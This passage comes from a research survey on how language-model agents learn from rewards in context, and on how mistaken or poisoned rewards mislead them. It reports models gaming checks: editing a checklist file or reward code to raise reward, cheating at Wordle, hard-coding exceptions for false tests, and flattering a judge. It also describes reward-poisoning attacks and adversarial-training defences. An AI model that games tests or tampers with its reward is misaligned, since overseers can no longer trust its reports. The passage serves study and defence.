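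*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* rewards Qwen3 models for the number of successes over three episodes. Two games, Mastermind and a maze, were held out of training. In the third episode of Mastermind, where the player works out a hidden sequence, the 8B model succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 27% for the untrained model and 21% for a model trained on the same training games one episode at a time. In the maze, the 8B model succeeded 55% of the time, compared with 22% for the untrained model and 45% for the single-episode model. A 14B version matched GPT-5.2 on average across the two games.

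These gains show that the models learned to use experience, but reward is only one part of that experience. Mastermind gives structured feedback on each guess, and the maze task includes a description of the walls around the player. A model could use this information to improve without seeing a reward. The main experiments in both projects did not alter the rewards, so they do not show how much training increased the models' dependence on reward. Some increase seems likely, because reports of success and failure were reliable throughout training and acting on them helped the models succeed.

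Rewards can also redirect a system without relying much on the model's own ability to use them. In *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026), one model reads a second model's past episodes and rewrites the second model's system prompt, the standing instructions in its context. In *TextualRL* (Huai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a model compares several attempts at the same task and proposes a limited edit to the instructions that all tasks share. A program adopts the edited version only if it passes a test based on rewards from separate validation tasks. This method raised accuracy by an average of 24.4 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 15.3 for Qwen3.8-27B across six benchmarks, without changing the weights.

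In such a system, the program selects attempts or instructions by their rewards, whether or not the model itself would follow those rewards. Kwon and colleagues saw a simple version of this effect when filling the context with the highest-scoring attempts worked better than filling it with the lowest-scoring ones. A model that mainly imitates will imitate whatever the program selects. If the rewards are wrong, the program can select the wrong attempts or instructions and so redirect the model, even if the model never sees a score.

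## Mistaken rewards and feedback

Rewards that arrive after deployment can be wrong by accident. A programmer might forget a requirement, a sensor might report in the wrong units, or someone might type the wrong answer into a test. A *misspecified reward* is an observed reward that differs from the true reward because of a mistake or omission. Deliberate corruption can have similar effects, but an attacker can choose the error that does the most harm. An agent that learns in context will usually treat a misspecified reward as evidence about its task, just as it would a correct one.

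### From a wrong number to a wrong goal

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) distinguishes requirements that a score omits from requirements that it measures incorrectly. In the simplest case of omission, the score leaves out something people value. Suppose a delivery robot receives a reward of 1 for every parcel it drops off, although customers also want the contents intact. In a few early episodes, it throws parcels instead of carrying them and finishes more deliveries. Its context now contains higher returns for throwing and no sign that anything broke, so the better the robot learns from its context, the more parcels it will throw.

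*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* describes a similar failure in agents that repeatedly rewrite code to improve an easily computed measurement. The measurement improves, but performance under more realistic evaluation stays the same or gets worse.

When the reward leaves out a penalty, an agent may pursue the right goal but cause harm on the way to it. In a version of the Dark Room with hidden obstacles, for example, the direct route to the goal might take six steps and cross two obstacles, while a detour takes eight steps and crosses none. In a 20-step episode, the direct route earns 15 and the detour 13. If the operators count each collision as −5, the true returns are 5 and 13. An agent that receives only the goal reward will prefer the direct route, and with more experience it will take that route more consistently.

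Recording rewards with the wrong sign can send the agent to the wrong place. In the earlier example with two possible goals, the agent starts with odds of 9 to 1 for A, and a visit to the goal pays 1 with probability 0.8. Suppose the goal is at A, but the program records every 1 as 0 and every 0 as 1. The agent will usually see zeros at A. After two zeros it goes to B, where it will usually see ones, and two ones there lower the odds for A to about 0.035 to 1. After these four visits, the agent has gone from 90% confidence that the goal is at A to about 97% confidence that it is at B.

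Errors of scale are sometimes harmless. Wahi points out that adding a constant to every score leaves the ranking of outputs unchanged. But an in-context learner may have learned what particular values mean. If the rewards in the Dark Room became 1 and 2 instead of 0 and 1, the goal would still give the highest reward, but an agent trained on the old values might conclude from its first 1 that it had reached the goal. A constant also matters when episodes vary in length, because an agent can collect more of it by taking longer. If only one part of the reward has the wrong scale, the ranking itself can change. For example, if someone enters damage in thousands of dollars, a robot might lose 1 for each minute of delay but only 0.001 for each broken parcel, so it could get a higher reward by hurrying even if it broke more parcels.

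Faulty evaluators are harder to notice because they can still judge most behaviour correctly. A judge may overrate long answers, or a test suite may contain one wrong answer. Such an evaluator looks accurate until the agent starts producing the behaviour it misjudges. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied this problem in training. When a language model learns from its own judgements without reference answers, its verdicts are not a reliable guide to whether the answers are correct.

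### The same mistake during training

All of these errors can also occur before deployment. Wahi notes that if a scorer overrates length, training can make a model wordier, a program that selects the highest-scoring answer will tend to pick a long one, and a program that optimizes prompts may add an instruction to elaborate. In ICRL, the error influences the agent's behavior through the record of past actions and rewards.

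An error during training changes the weights, usually over many updates. Every copy of the model then carries the result, and removing it takes more training. An error in the context leaves the weights intact and affects only the agents whose records contain it, but it can act much faster. With the inverted rewards, two visits were enough to make the agent leave the right place, and both could happen within one long episode.

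For an agent that reads its rewards, the effect of a training error also depends on whether the error reached the input. Suppose that in the two-goal example, the designers invert the rewards throughout training, both in the agent's input and in the signal that updates the weights. This has the same effect as swapping the two places, so the network still learns to go where it reads ones, but it learns that they are usually at B. If the rewards are correct after deployment, it starts at B and moves to A after a couple of zeros. But if the designers invert only the training signal and leave the input correct, the network learns to avoid places where it reads ones. Correct rewards after deployment will then keep sending it to the wrong place.

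Clearing the context can remove the effect of a wrong reward, but the same error will recur until somebody repairs the sensor or test that produced it. Clearing also deletes whatever the agent learned from correct rewards.

A mistaken reward can affect an agent for longer when the agent stores it in memory. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes a customer service agent that granted an unreasonable refund and was rated highly for it. An agent that remembers this as a success can use it as a reason to grant the next unreasonable refund. In the paper's tests, several language models behaved unsafely when they had a memory of past successes and failures, but none of them did so without it. *ANCHOR* (2026) attributes this kind of failure to shortcuts that agents learn from highly rated interactions. Experience can mislead an agent even if the ratings were right at the time. *Where Should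 LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* found that retained experience reduced repeated exploration but could also encourage agents to skip checks that the current task needed.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested how memory affects cheating at the word-guessing game Wordle when the solution is hidden somewhere the model can find it. Each model played 20 series of ten games and kept its memory throughout a series. Three models, GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, often played several games before they found the solution. Once a model had cheated, it almost always cheated again. Memory is the obvious explanation, but cheating may have been likely in some series from the start, regardless of what the model remembered. Clearing the memory after the first cheat would test whether memory causes the repeated cheating.

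A wrong lesson can also spread if a program writes it into shared instructions. Wahi reports that changing a prompt in a production system raised a judge's pass rate for the model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had made the model adopt the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the model's precision at identifying defects did not change. An error like this affects every later input that uses the prompt. But people can read the prompt, compare it with earlier versions and restore one of them, which is much harder with a lesson stored in weights.

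### Early findings in language models

*In-context reward hacking* means raising the observed score or satisfying the feedback at the expense of the intended task, without any weight update. Three studies from 2024 brought it to researchers' attention. One of them, *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* by Alexander Pan and colleagues, examined an objective that omitted part of what was intended. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model in that study repeatedly revised tweets to increase engagement, and the tweets also became more toxic. The experiment used simulated readers.

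Pan, He and colleagues studied a faulty evaluator. They used GPT-3.5 as both author and judge. The author revised a real college application essay five times, and before each revision it received the judge's comments and scores from 1 to 10. People with a background in the humanities scored the same essays using the same rubric. The judge's scores rose far above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation.

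The researchers also gave each essay to a copy of the judge that had not read the earlier conversation, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. Wording that generally fools GPT-3.5 would presumably have fooled this copy too, so the error seems to have come largely from the judge's context. In line with this, the gap between the judge and the human annotators became statistically insignificant when the author and the judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds. With GPT-4 in both roles, the judge's scores were still inflated, but the human scores rose in the later rounds.

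*Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) examined what happens when a model can get a high reward only by being dishonest. In one task, a model had to report on a checklist of research work that it had not finished. The reward depended on the checklist file's contents, so the model could raise the reward by editing the file. After a low reward, the model saw the number, reflected on how to improve and tried again with the whole exchange in its context.

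In 10,000 independent attempts, GPT-4o mini never edited the file to get the reward, but it did so in 2% of 512 runs with reflection. Other models, including GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1-preview, almost never edited the file without reflection but did so at rates of up to 97% with it. More capable models generally started doing this sooner and did it more often. With reflection alone, neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4o mini succeeded at a harder task that required changing the code that computed the reward.

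McKee-Reid and colleagues' results show that several attempts with feedback can lead a model to behaviour that almost never appears in single attempts. They took the tasks, with minor changes, from Denison and colleagues. Honest work could not earn a high reward in these tasks, and the prompt told the model that it was too late to finish the checklist, so the rates do not indicate how often models would cheat in ordinary work. The researchers also did not separate the effect of the reward from that of the instruction to reflect.

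A second experiment shows how such behaviour can outlast the context. The researchers trained GPT-4o mini on its own high-scoring attempts. When those attempts came from runs with reflection, two of three training runs produced a model that tampered with its reward code in later tests, though very rarely. Models trained on single attempts never did so. Clearing the context would not undo this change, because training had copied the shortcut into the weights.

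### Swapped answers in coding tests

In *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the models receive feedback that looks genuine but is sometimes false, whereas those early tasks invited them to cheat. COBALT is a method for training language models to improve a program over several rounds. In each round, the model writes a program, and the environment returns one of the public tests that the program fails, with the input, the program's output and the expected output.

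To create false feedback, the researchers chose two of a problem's public tests and swapped their expected outputs. In a problem about prime numbers, for example, the answer should be false for 0 and true for 2, and the swapped tests demanded the reverse. They did this for 184 coding tasks. The models' accuracy was the share of their programs that solved the task according to separate hidden tests, which remained correct. All six models that the researchers evaluated did worse after receiving feedback than on their first attempt:

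| Model | First program | After one revision | After eight revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 8B | 30.2% | 25.5% | 25.0% |
| R1-Distill 8B, trained with COBALT | 40.3% | 37.9% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 38.7% | 34.3% | 34.7% |
| Qwen3 8B, trained with COBALT | 47.0% | 41.5% | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.9% | 60.5% | 51.2% |
| GPT-5 | 82.4% | 71.4% | 78.1% |

The experiment is a severe one because each problem had only four public tests, and two of them were false. A correct program fails only the two swapped tests, so all the feedback about its failures is wrong. The models could have kept their programs unchanged, but little in the feedback indicated that they should.

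Claude's accuracy fell over most of the eight rounds, although it kept improving on the original tasks. GPT-5's accuracy fluctuated, rising from 71.4% after one revision to 79.7% after two, then falling to 73.4% after three. Chen and colleagues explain that GPT-5 tended to change its program to satisfy the latest test, then change it back when a correct test appeared. Its errors were easier to reverse than Claude's, but it did not use the earlier rounds to work out which tests were false.

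The researchers then looked for individual cases of hacking. They counted a revision if the model had just seen a false test that its program failed, and its new program passed both that test and all the correct public tests. They used GPT-5 to sort these revisions into three main types, and its labels matched their own on 47 of 50 examples.

- *Hard coding* adds an exception for the false test. After a test demanded "true" for 0, a model added a line to its prime-number program that returned true for exactly that input. It had already stopped treating 2 as prime because of earlier feedback.
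- *Logic overfitting* adds a more general rule that the problem does not call for, such as shifting all the numbers in a list so that the smallest is 1.
- *Semantic drift* changes which problem the program solves. One problem asked for the least a shopper could pay if he stole items while the cashier was busy. A false test demanded 0 in a case where he had no time to steal anything. The model removed the rule that covered this case, and its new program returned 0 for every input.

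Semantic drift was the most common type in most of the models. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models often inferred from the false test that they had misunderstood the problem. Many cases of drift therefore seem to be mistakes rather than "hacking", since an expected output is normally evidence of what the user wants. This explanation is less convincing for hard coding, where the model makes an exception for one input and leaves the rest of its solution alone. In both cases, though, the program satisfies the feedback but departs from the task.

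Training made the problem much more frequent. The researchers identified 229 hacking behaviours in the original Qwen3 8B's revisions, and 855 after ordinary fine-tuning on coding problems followed by COBALT. They reported no count between the two stages, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The increase is probably partly because the feedback during training was correct. The model learned that revising its code to pass a failed test tends to earn reward, and it had little opportunity to learn when to ignore a failed test.

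Surprisingly, accuracy did not fall in proportion. Over eight revisions, the original model's accuracy dropped by 4.0 percentage points and the trained model's by 5.5. This may be partly because 435 of the 855 cases were hard coding. A program with an exception for a single input, such as a function that classifies 0 as prime, can pass every hidden test and still give its users a wrong answer, so the accuracy figures may miss many of these changes.

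Chen and colleagues then added false feedback to the training data. They took earlier attempts at 4,327 problems with swapped tests, ran the latest program on those tests, and replaced the original feedback with the false result. This gave 6,894 more examples for Qwen3 8B. Hacking behaviours fell from 855 to 85, of which 64 were semantic drift. Accuracy on the 184 tasks now rose over the eight revisions, from 47.7% to 50.5%. R1-Distill 8B improved less, with hacking behaviours falling from 196 to 119. Its accuracy rose at first but ended slightly below where it had started.

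After training with false feedback, Qwen3 8B's accuracy with eight revisions fell from 37.96% to 37.43% on LiveCodeBench, a held-out benchmark with correct tests. That drop could easily be chance, and R1-Distill 8B gained about one point. The results on the 184 tasks are more concerning, because Qwen3 8B became better at resisting false tests but worse at acting on correct ones. The share of cases in which it passed the test it was shown fell from 15.4% to 2.1% when the test was false, but also from 65.3% to 51.5% when the test was correct.

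Most of the second change came from hard problems. On problems that the model could solve at least a quarter of the time, the rate for correct tests hardly moved, from 74.8% to 74.4%, while the rate for false ones still fell from 13.5% to 1.6%. The researchers also read 50 runs in which the model had not acted on correct feedback. In most, it had tried to follow the feedback and failed, but in nine it had wondered whether the test was wrong. Apparently, a model recognizes false tests best when it can work out the answer another way. When it can't, it has to decide how far to trust the test, and training on false tests makes it trust all tests less.

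### Why a failed test may matter more than a score

Chen and colleagues' results contrast with those of Kwon, Koh and colleagues, who found that flipping the numerical rewards for a small model's earlier programs had little effect. One possible reason is that a failed test is more specific than a pass rate. If the feedback gives "true" as the expected output for the input 0, only programs that return true for 0 can satisfy it, so the feedback indicates what to change. The expected output also looks like part of the specification, which language models have learned to follow.

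This is an inference from separate experiments with different models, prompts and tasks, and neither study tested it. The swapped tests may also reveal weaker influences, because unnecessary changes to a correct program can only lower its accuracy. A direct test would give the same model the same swapped tests in two forms, once with the details of the failure and once with only the resulting score.

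If the inference is right, detailed feedback makes an agent easier both to help and to mislead. With correct tests, Qwen3 8B trained with COBALT improved from 46.6% to 56.9% over eight revisions on the original set of 250 problems. If operators replaced the tests with scores alone to limit the damage from incorrect tests, they would probably lose much of this gain.

### A cost signal and a budget

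For the obstacles in the Dark Room, designers can give the agent a second signal for harm instead of making it doubt its rewards. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2025; revised 2026) introduced one such method, SCARED. After each action, the agent receives a reward and a cost, and both go into its context. The operators set a budget δ, the most cost they will accept in an episode. The agent should earn as much reward as it can while keeping its expected cost per episode at or below δ.

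During training, the method maximizes

total return − λ × Σₖ max(0, expected cost of episode k − δ).

An episode within the budget brings no penalty, so the agent gains nothing by being more cautious than the operators ask. The multiplier λ rises as long as any episode exceeds the budget. The agent also receives its remaining budget as an input, and the budget varies during training, so the agent can learn to behave differently when less of it remains. After training, the agent's weights stay fixed. Moeini and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, if this procedure settles on a policy, that policy is the best one that stays within the budget. They did not prove that training will reach such a policy.

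They tested the method in five environments. One was a 9 by 9 Dark Room with 25 hidden obstacles, where the agent received a penalty of 1 for stepping on an obstacle. In two others, simulated robots had to find a goal but could not sense hazards from a distance. In these three environments, the goals and hazards were mostly near the centre during training and mostly near the edges in the tests. In the last two, robots ran under a hidden speed limit, and the tests used limits that the agents had not trained on.

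In all five environments, the agent's returns rose and its costs fell as its record grew. With a larger cost budget it took more risks and earned more reward, and nearly all episodes stayed within the budget. A version of Algorithm Distillation trained on the histories of a safety-conscious learning program adapted more slowly than the agent in the Dark Room, and with one of the running robots its costs rose while its returns fell.

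Even so, SCARED relies on the frozen network to respond properly to the remaining budget. In *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) added a second network that predicts, before each action, how much cost will follow from each option. If the prediction exceeds the remaining budget, the program multiplies the option's weight by e^(−excess). With a budget of 3 left and a predicted cost of 5, the option keeps about 14% of its weight. After a short period of experience, this check gave higher returns than SCARED in four of the five environments, with equal or lower average costs in all of them. The agent still exceeded its budget at times, mostly when the budget was close to zero.

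A later method by the same group, presented in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026), works with Algorithm Distillation and responds to the costs the agent actually incurs. It multiplies the probability of each action by e^(−λ × predicted cost). It raises λ after an episode that exceeds the budget and lowers it, if it is above zero, after one that stays under it. The method reduced the average cost in all five environments but also reduced the final return in four. It does not guarantee that the agent will stay within its budget, partly because it predicts cost only for the next step.

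All three methods rely on the observed cost, which can be wrong in the same ways as the reward. If a sensor misses half of all collisions, an agent that keeps its recorded cost at 5 will have a true cost of about 10. The multiplier λ will not rise, because the recorded cost is within budget. If the sensor reports false collisions at the goal, the agent may avoid the goal. If nobody anticipated a hazard, the cost does not include it. Moeini and colleagues warn that their method does not eliminate the risk from hazards that the designers did not model, and they recommend using it alongside human oversight and other safety measures.

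An imperfect cost signal can still help if it does not make the same errors as the reward. In the example with two routes to the goal, the reward alone favours the direct route, which crosses two obstacles. A sensor that misses half of all collisions would record an average cost of 1 for that route and 0 for the detour. An agent that keeps its average recorded cost within a budget of 0.5 could take the direct route in at most half of its episodes, and one with a budget of 0 would have to take the detour every time.

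## Manipulated rewards and training against them

*Reward poisoning* is the deliberate alteration of the rewards an agent observes. The attacker doesn't need access to the weights, and often doesn't need to break into the system. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (Ma and Zhou, 2023) gives the examples of customers who write fake reviews to mislead a recommendation system and malware that produces false clicks on search results.

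Reward poisoning after deployment has no effect on a fixed policy that receives no rewards. To influence such an agent, an attacker has to alter the rewards during training or tamper with what the agent observes. For example, small changes to the pixels of a video game can make a trained player choose a bad move. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* that this kind of tampering leaves the policy unchanged, whereas an attacker can also attack the policy of an agent that never stops learning.

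An agent that learns in context has frozen weights, but its context includes rewards, so manipulated rewards can redirect it just as they can redirect an agent that never stops learning. Sasnauskas and colleagues describe poisoning these rewards as an attack on the learning algorithm that the network carries out in its context.

### The contamination model

To study such attacks, Sasnauskas and colleagues borrowed a model from statistics called ε-contamination. At each step the environment produces a true reward r, and the agent observes

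- a reward chosen by the attacker, with probability ε;
- r itself, with probability 1 − ε.

The attacker sees the true reward r before choosing whether to replace it. The agent sees only the resulting reward and doesn't know whether it is genuine. The researchers score the agent on the true rewards, so it gains nothing from a high reward that the attacker invented.

The attacker tries to maximize

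−(agent's true return) − λ × max(0, size of the alterations − B),

where B is the attacker's budget and λ is the penalty for exceeding it. (The full version also penalizes alterations that vary too much.) In the main experiments, the attacker adds a fixed amount to each option's reward whenever it has control.

*Adversarial training* trains the agent against these attackers. Sasnauskas and colleagues started with an ordinary Decision-Pretrained Transformer, drew 200 tasks, and gave each task its own attacker. In every round, the agent played all the tasks with poisoned rewards. The researchers updated each attacker to lower the agent's true return, and updated the agent's weights so that it could better predict the truly best action from the poisoned record. After the last round, they froze the weights and tested the agent on new tasks against attackers from separate training runs.

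### Results with bandits and grids

The first test used bandits with five arms, each with an average reward between 0 and 1. An agent made 500 choices, and the attacker controlled 40% of the rewards. With a budget of 3, the attacker could shift the rewards of all five arms by about 1.3 at once, which is more than the range of the averages. The table gives each agent's regret, measured in true reward. Choosing at random would give a regret of about 167.

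| Agent | Clean rewards | Attacker trained against the ordinary transformer | Random alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 97.7 | 34.2 |
| UCB adapted to resist corruption | 15.8 | 85.0 | 31.8 |
| Ordinary Decision-Pretrained Transformer | 11.5 | 59.4 | 37.2 |
| Adversarially trained version | 13.0 | 24.8 | 38.7 |

The attacker multiplied the ordinary transformer's regret by five, but the adversarially trained version had less than half as much regret under the same attacker. With clean rewards, the adversarially trained version did only slightly worse than the ordinary one. It also coped with attackers trained against other algorithms, such as Thompson sampling, so its robustness was not limited to one attacker.

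However, adversarial training did not protect against random alterations. The new agent has probably learned what harmful attackers tend to do, and random shifts don't follow that pattern. Training against random shifts instead of a learned attacker was less effective, leaving a regret of about 40 under the attacker in the table.

One reason the agent could resist at all, with an attacker controlling two in five rewards, is that it had learned roughly what true rewards look like. Suppose an arm's true average is 0.8 and the attacker subtracts 1.3 whenever it can. The arm's rewards then form two groups, one around 0.8 and the other around −0.5. No arm in training had an average below 0, so the lower group has to be false, and the agent can judge the arm by the upper group. Sasnauskas and colleagues suggest more generally that an agent that has learned the distribution of tasks can discount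 alterations that are implausible under it.

The results on a more structured problem fit that explanation. The average rewards of its ten arms all depended on the same two hidden numbers, so the rewards of some arms helped predict the rewards of the others. The ordinary transformer's regret rose from 3.4 with clean rewards to 71.4 under an attacker trained against it. The adversarially trained version had a regret of 2.5 under that same attacker and 3.9 with clean rewards. If anything, it did better under attack, perhaps because the altered rewards revealed which arm the attack was meant to hide.

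The researchers also built a 5 by 5 version of the Dark Room with two goals, one giving a reward of 1 per step and the other 2. Each episode lasted 200 steps. The ordinary transformer's average return fell from 306.8 with clean rewards to 143.5 under its attacker. An agent that went straight to the lesser goal and stayed there would have earned nearly 200, so the attack did more than redirect the transformer to that goal. The adversarially trained version earned 267.5 under the same attacker.

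In one training run, the attacker added 1 to the reward at the better goal, so the agent observed a 3, a value that had not occurred in its original training. The agent mistakenly settled at a low-reward cell, whereas an agent that simply preferred larger numbers would have stayed at the goal. An attacker can therefore do harm by *raising* the reward for the right behaviour, although this agent had learned to ignore the alteration by the next round.

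Attackers that can react to the agent are more dangerous than fixed ones. Sasnauskas and colleagues gave the bandit attacker a transformer, which read the agent's past choices and the true rewards before deciding what to report. This *adaptive* attacker raised the regret of an agent that had trained only against fixed alterations to 88.1, from 22.8 under a fixed attacker. An agent that had trained against adaptive attackers kept its regret to 37.1. It did worse on clean rewards, though, with a regret of 21.3 compared with 13.8. The results under adaptive attack varied a lot between runs (the confidence interval around 88.1 is ±20), but the gap between 88.1 and 37.1 is much too large for this variation to explain.

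The method's use outside simulations is limited because it requires knowing the true best action for every training task, and its designers have to guess what kind of attacker the agent will meet. Replacing 30% of the best actions in the training data with the second-best ones raised regret under attack from 24.8 to 41.9.

Algorithm Distillation trains a transformer to copy a learning algorithm instead of predicting the best action. In the same bandits, a transformer that had copied Thompson sampling was vulnerable, with a regret of 84.5, while one that had copied the corruption-resistant UCB did slightly better than the ordinary Decision-Pretrained Transformer. Teaching resistance this way would require histories of an algorithm that keeps improving while under attack, and Sasnauskas and colleagues note that these are hard to collect.

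### The price of distrust

When rewards are always 0 or 1, no value is implausible enough to discard, so an agent that expects tampering has to trust every reward less. We can calculate what the agent loses by this using the example with two possible goals. As before, the odds start at 9 to 1 for A, and a visit gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 at the goal and 0.2 at the other place. An agent that trusts its rewards leaves A after two zeros.

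Now suppose the agent assumes that 40% of observed rewards are coin flips. If the goal is at A, the probability of observing a zero there is

0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.32,

and if the goal is at B, it is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68. Each zero therefore multiplies the odds for A by 0.32/0.68, or about 0.47, where the trusting agent would multiply them by 0.25.

| Zeros in a row at A | Odds for A | Probability of B |
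|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 4.24 | 19% |
| 2 | 1.99 | 33% |
| 3 | 0.94 | 52% |
| 4 | 0.44 | 69% |

This agent leaves only after seeing three zeros. If 40% of rewards really are coin flips, its caution makes it less likely to leave the goal by mistake. Out of 900 trusting agents with the goal at A, about 92 would see zeros on their first two visits and leave. If all 900 were cautious, only about 29 would see three zeros in a row and leave.

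If the rewards have not been manipulated, the same caution delays agents that ought to leave. When the goal is at B, 64 of 100 trusting agents go there after two visits, but only 51 of 100 cautious ones go after three. The delay grows with the strength of the prior. At odds of 99 to 1, the cautious agent needs seven rewards of zero before it leaves, while the trusting agent needs four. At a million to one, they need 19 and ten. An operator who wants to correct the agent's goal after deployment has to overcome the same resistance as an attacker, because the agent can tell them apart only by the rewards.

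The experiments show a similar drawback. In the grid with two goals, the adversarially trained transformer earned 267.4 when rewards were not manipulated, 13% less than the ordinary transformer. Language models that had practised on false coding tests also became slower to act on correct ones.

Coin flips are also a poor model of an attacker. Suppose the goal is at A, and an attacker who controls 40% of the rewards always reports 0 at A and 1 at B. If the other rewards are 1 with probability 0.8 at A and 0.2 at B, the agent sees a reward of 1 at A 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of the time and at B 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 = 52% of the time, so B looks better. The cautious agent takes longer to be misled, but the evidence still favors B on average, and more visits make the agent more confident in the wrong place. In this example, the attacker must control more than 37.5% of the rewards to make B look better than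 A.

An agent that knew exactly how the attacker worked could still get the right answer, because it would recognize 48% at A and 52% at B as a sign of a hidden goal at A. It would need several hundred visits to be confident of such a small difference. Adversarial training aims to produce roughly this kind of agent. Sasnauskas and colleagues argue that if training reaches an equilibrium between agent and attackers, the agent will perform posterior sampling with a "corrected" posterior that accounts for the tampering. Their argument requires the corrupted rewards to still contain enough information to identify the true averages, and they have not proved that training reaches the equilibrium.

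### Lowering returns and installing goals

All the attackers in these experiments aimed only to lower the agent's true return, and Sasnauskas and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that force a chosen policy. The fall from 306.8 to 143.5 is therefore evidence that poisoned rewards can greatly reduce an agent's performance, but weaker evidence that an attacker could use them to make the agent pursue a particular goal.

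Earlier research tended to separate attackers' aims by timing. *Sampling Attacks on Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes attacks during training as attempts to enforce a target policy, and attacks after deployment as attempts to make a finished policy perform worse. That division made sense when agents stopped learning at deployment. An agent that learns in context keeps learning after deployment, so nothing obvious prevents an attacker from pursuing either aim at that stage.

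Theorems about ordinary learning programs suggest that an attacker can install a behaviour with small changes to rewards. For bandits with random rewards, Ma (2018) reports in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* that an attacker can control which arm an algorithm chooses with an effort that grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. Ma and Zhou extended the idea to bandits whose rewards follow no fixed distribution. Their result covers every "no-regret" algorithm, meaning one whose average regret per choice shrinks towards zero. An attacker who can alter rewards within their normal range can make any such algorithm choose a target arm in almost every round. As the number of rounds grows, the share of rounds in which the algorithm chooses another arm and the average alteration per round both shrink towards zero.

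The proof relies on the algorithm's ability to find the best arm. An algorithm that receives only altered rewards behaves exactly as it would if those rewards were real, so if the target arm is the best one under the altered rewards, a good algorithm will find it. As the algorithm's regret guarantee improves, the attack becomes more reliable and requires less total change to the rewards.

Ma and Zhou also explain why low regret doesn't prove safety. In one of their examples, the rewards of two arms differ by 1/√T per round, where T is the number of rounds. Always choosing the worse arm for 10,000 rounds gives a regret of 100, which is low enough to meet a standard guarantee. An attacker who benefits from that arm would succeed completely with little effect on regret. Similarly, if the two best arms in the five-armed bandits had average rewards of 0.80 and 0.79, an attacker could keep the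 agent on the second for all 500 choices at a regret of only 5. The adversarially trained transformer's score of 24.8 can't rule out that kind of control.

In tasks with more than one state, how much the attacker can change each reward becomes important. Zhang and colleagues studied Q-learning, whose estimates an attacker tries to push towards a target policy. Suppose that in every state the best action is worth 1 more than the one the attacker wants, and γ is 0.9. Their theorems then give two thresholds:

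- If the attacker can change each reward by less than (1 − γ)/2 = 0.05, it cannot make the agent settle on the target policy, though the agent may not settle on the correct policy either.
- If the attacker can change each reward by more than (1 + γ)/2 = 0.95, it can enforce the target policy at all but a finite number of steps.

One defence is therefore to design rewards so that good actions are worth much more than bad ones. The speed of an attack also depends on what the attacker knows. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an attacker who can see the agent's estimates can succeed in a number of steps polynomial in the number of states, while one who cannot may need exponentially many.

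These theorems don't automatically apply to a transformer with frozen weights. They concern programs that keep learning indefinitely and, with Q-learning, can come to value any action in any state, whereas an in-context learner has a limited context window and a task prior. An attacker could probably send a Dark Room agent to any cell by rewarding it there, but could not easily teach it to walk in circles, for the same reasons an operator could not. Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which an attacker uses rewards to steer such an agent to a goal the attacker chose. The case that this would work therefore rests on the bandit theorems and on ordinary experiments in which unmanipulated rewards redirect these agents.

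### When no reward can be trusted

Everitt and colleagues analysed the problem without assuming a particular attacker. Their theory includes the impossibility result from the first section. If rewards can be distorted in any way, two worlds with opposite true rewards can look identical to an agent, so no agent can do well in both. The natural response is to rule out extreme distortions and build an agent that treats observed reward only as evidence about true reward.

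An agent that maximizes expected *true* reward can still do almost as badly as possible. Everitt and colleagues showed this by giving such an agent a prior over worlds with many good states, where at most two states have corrupt rewards and the agent can go to any state and stay there. With 100 states that might be corrupt, its average loss in the worst case approaches 0.99 per step, where 1 is the most an agent can earn.

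To see why, suppose the agent has visited every state and settled on the one that its prior and the observed rewards favour. Another permitted world has the same observed rewards, but in that world the chosen state's observed reward is corrupt and its true reward is the lowest of all. The agent does the same thing in both worlds. More visits don't help, because the distortion in each state never changes.

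In the contamination model, by contrast, 60% of the rewards at every arm are genuine, so an agent that returns to an arm gets fresh evidence and can learn to separate the genuine rewards from the false ones. If the attacker controlled every reward at an arm, as with a permanently broken sensor, adversarial training could help much less.

One way to guard against falsely high rewards is to let the agent learn about a state from a source outside it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only by being there, so it has nothing to check a false reward against. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. If the robot can ask someone in the kitchen what showering is worth, the short circuit no longer affects the answer.

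They call this *decoupled* feedback and prove when it is sufficient. Let q be the largest possible number of corrupt states. The agent can learn all the true rewards if it can get information about each state's reward from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states. With q = 1, three states are enough, because at most one can be wrong and the other two form a correct majority. Careful human evaluations of past situations could meet this condition, and so could stories that describe what people value. Watching a person act is a borderline case, since the actions mostly reveal the value of nearby states.

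For an in-context learner, this would mean putting several independent judgements of the same behaviour into the context. The judgements wouldn't be independent if one program collected them all and wrote them into the record, because an attacker who controlled that program could change every one. The theorem also assumes that errors depend on where the agent is when it receives the information, so it doesn't cover an evaluator who misjudges the same behaviour every time.

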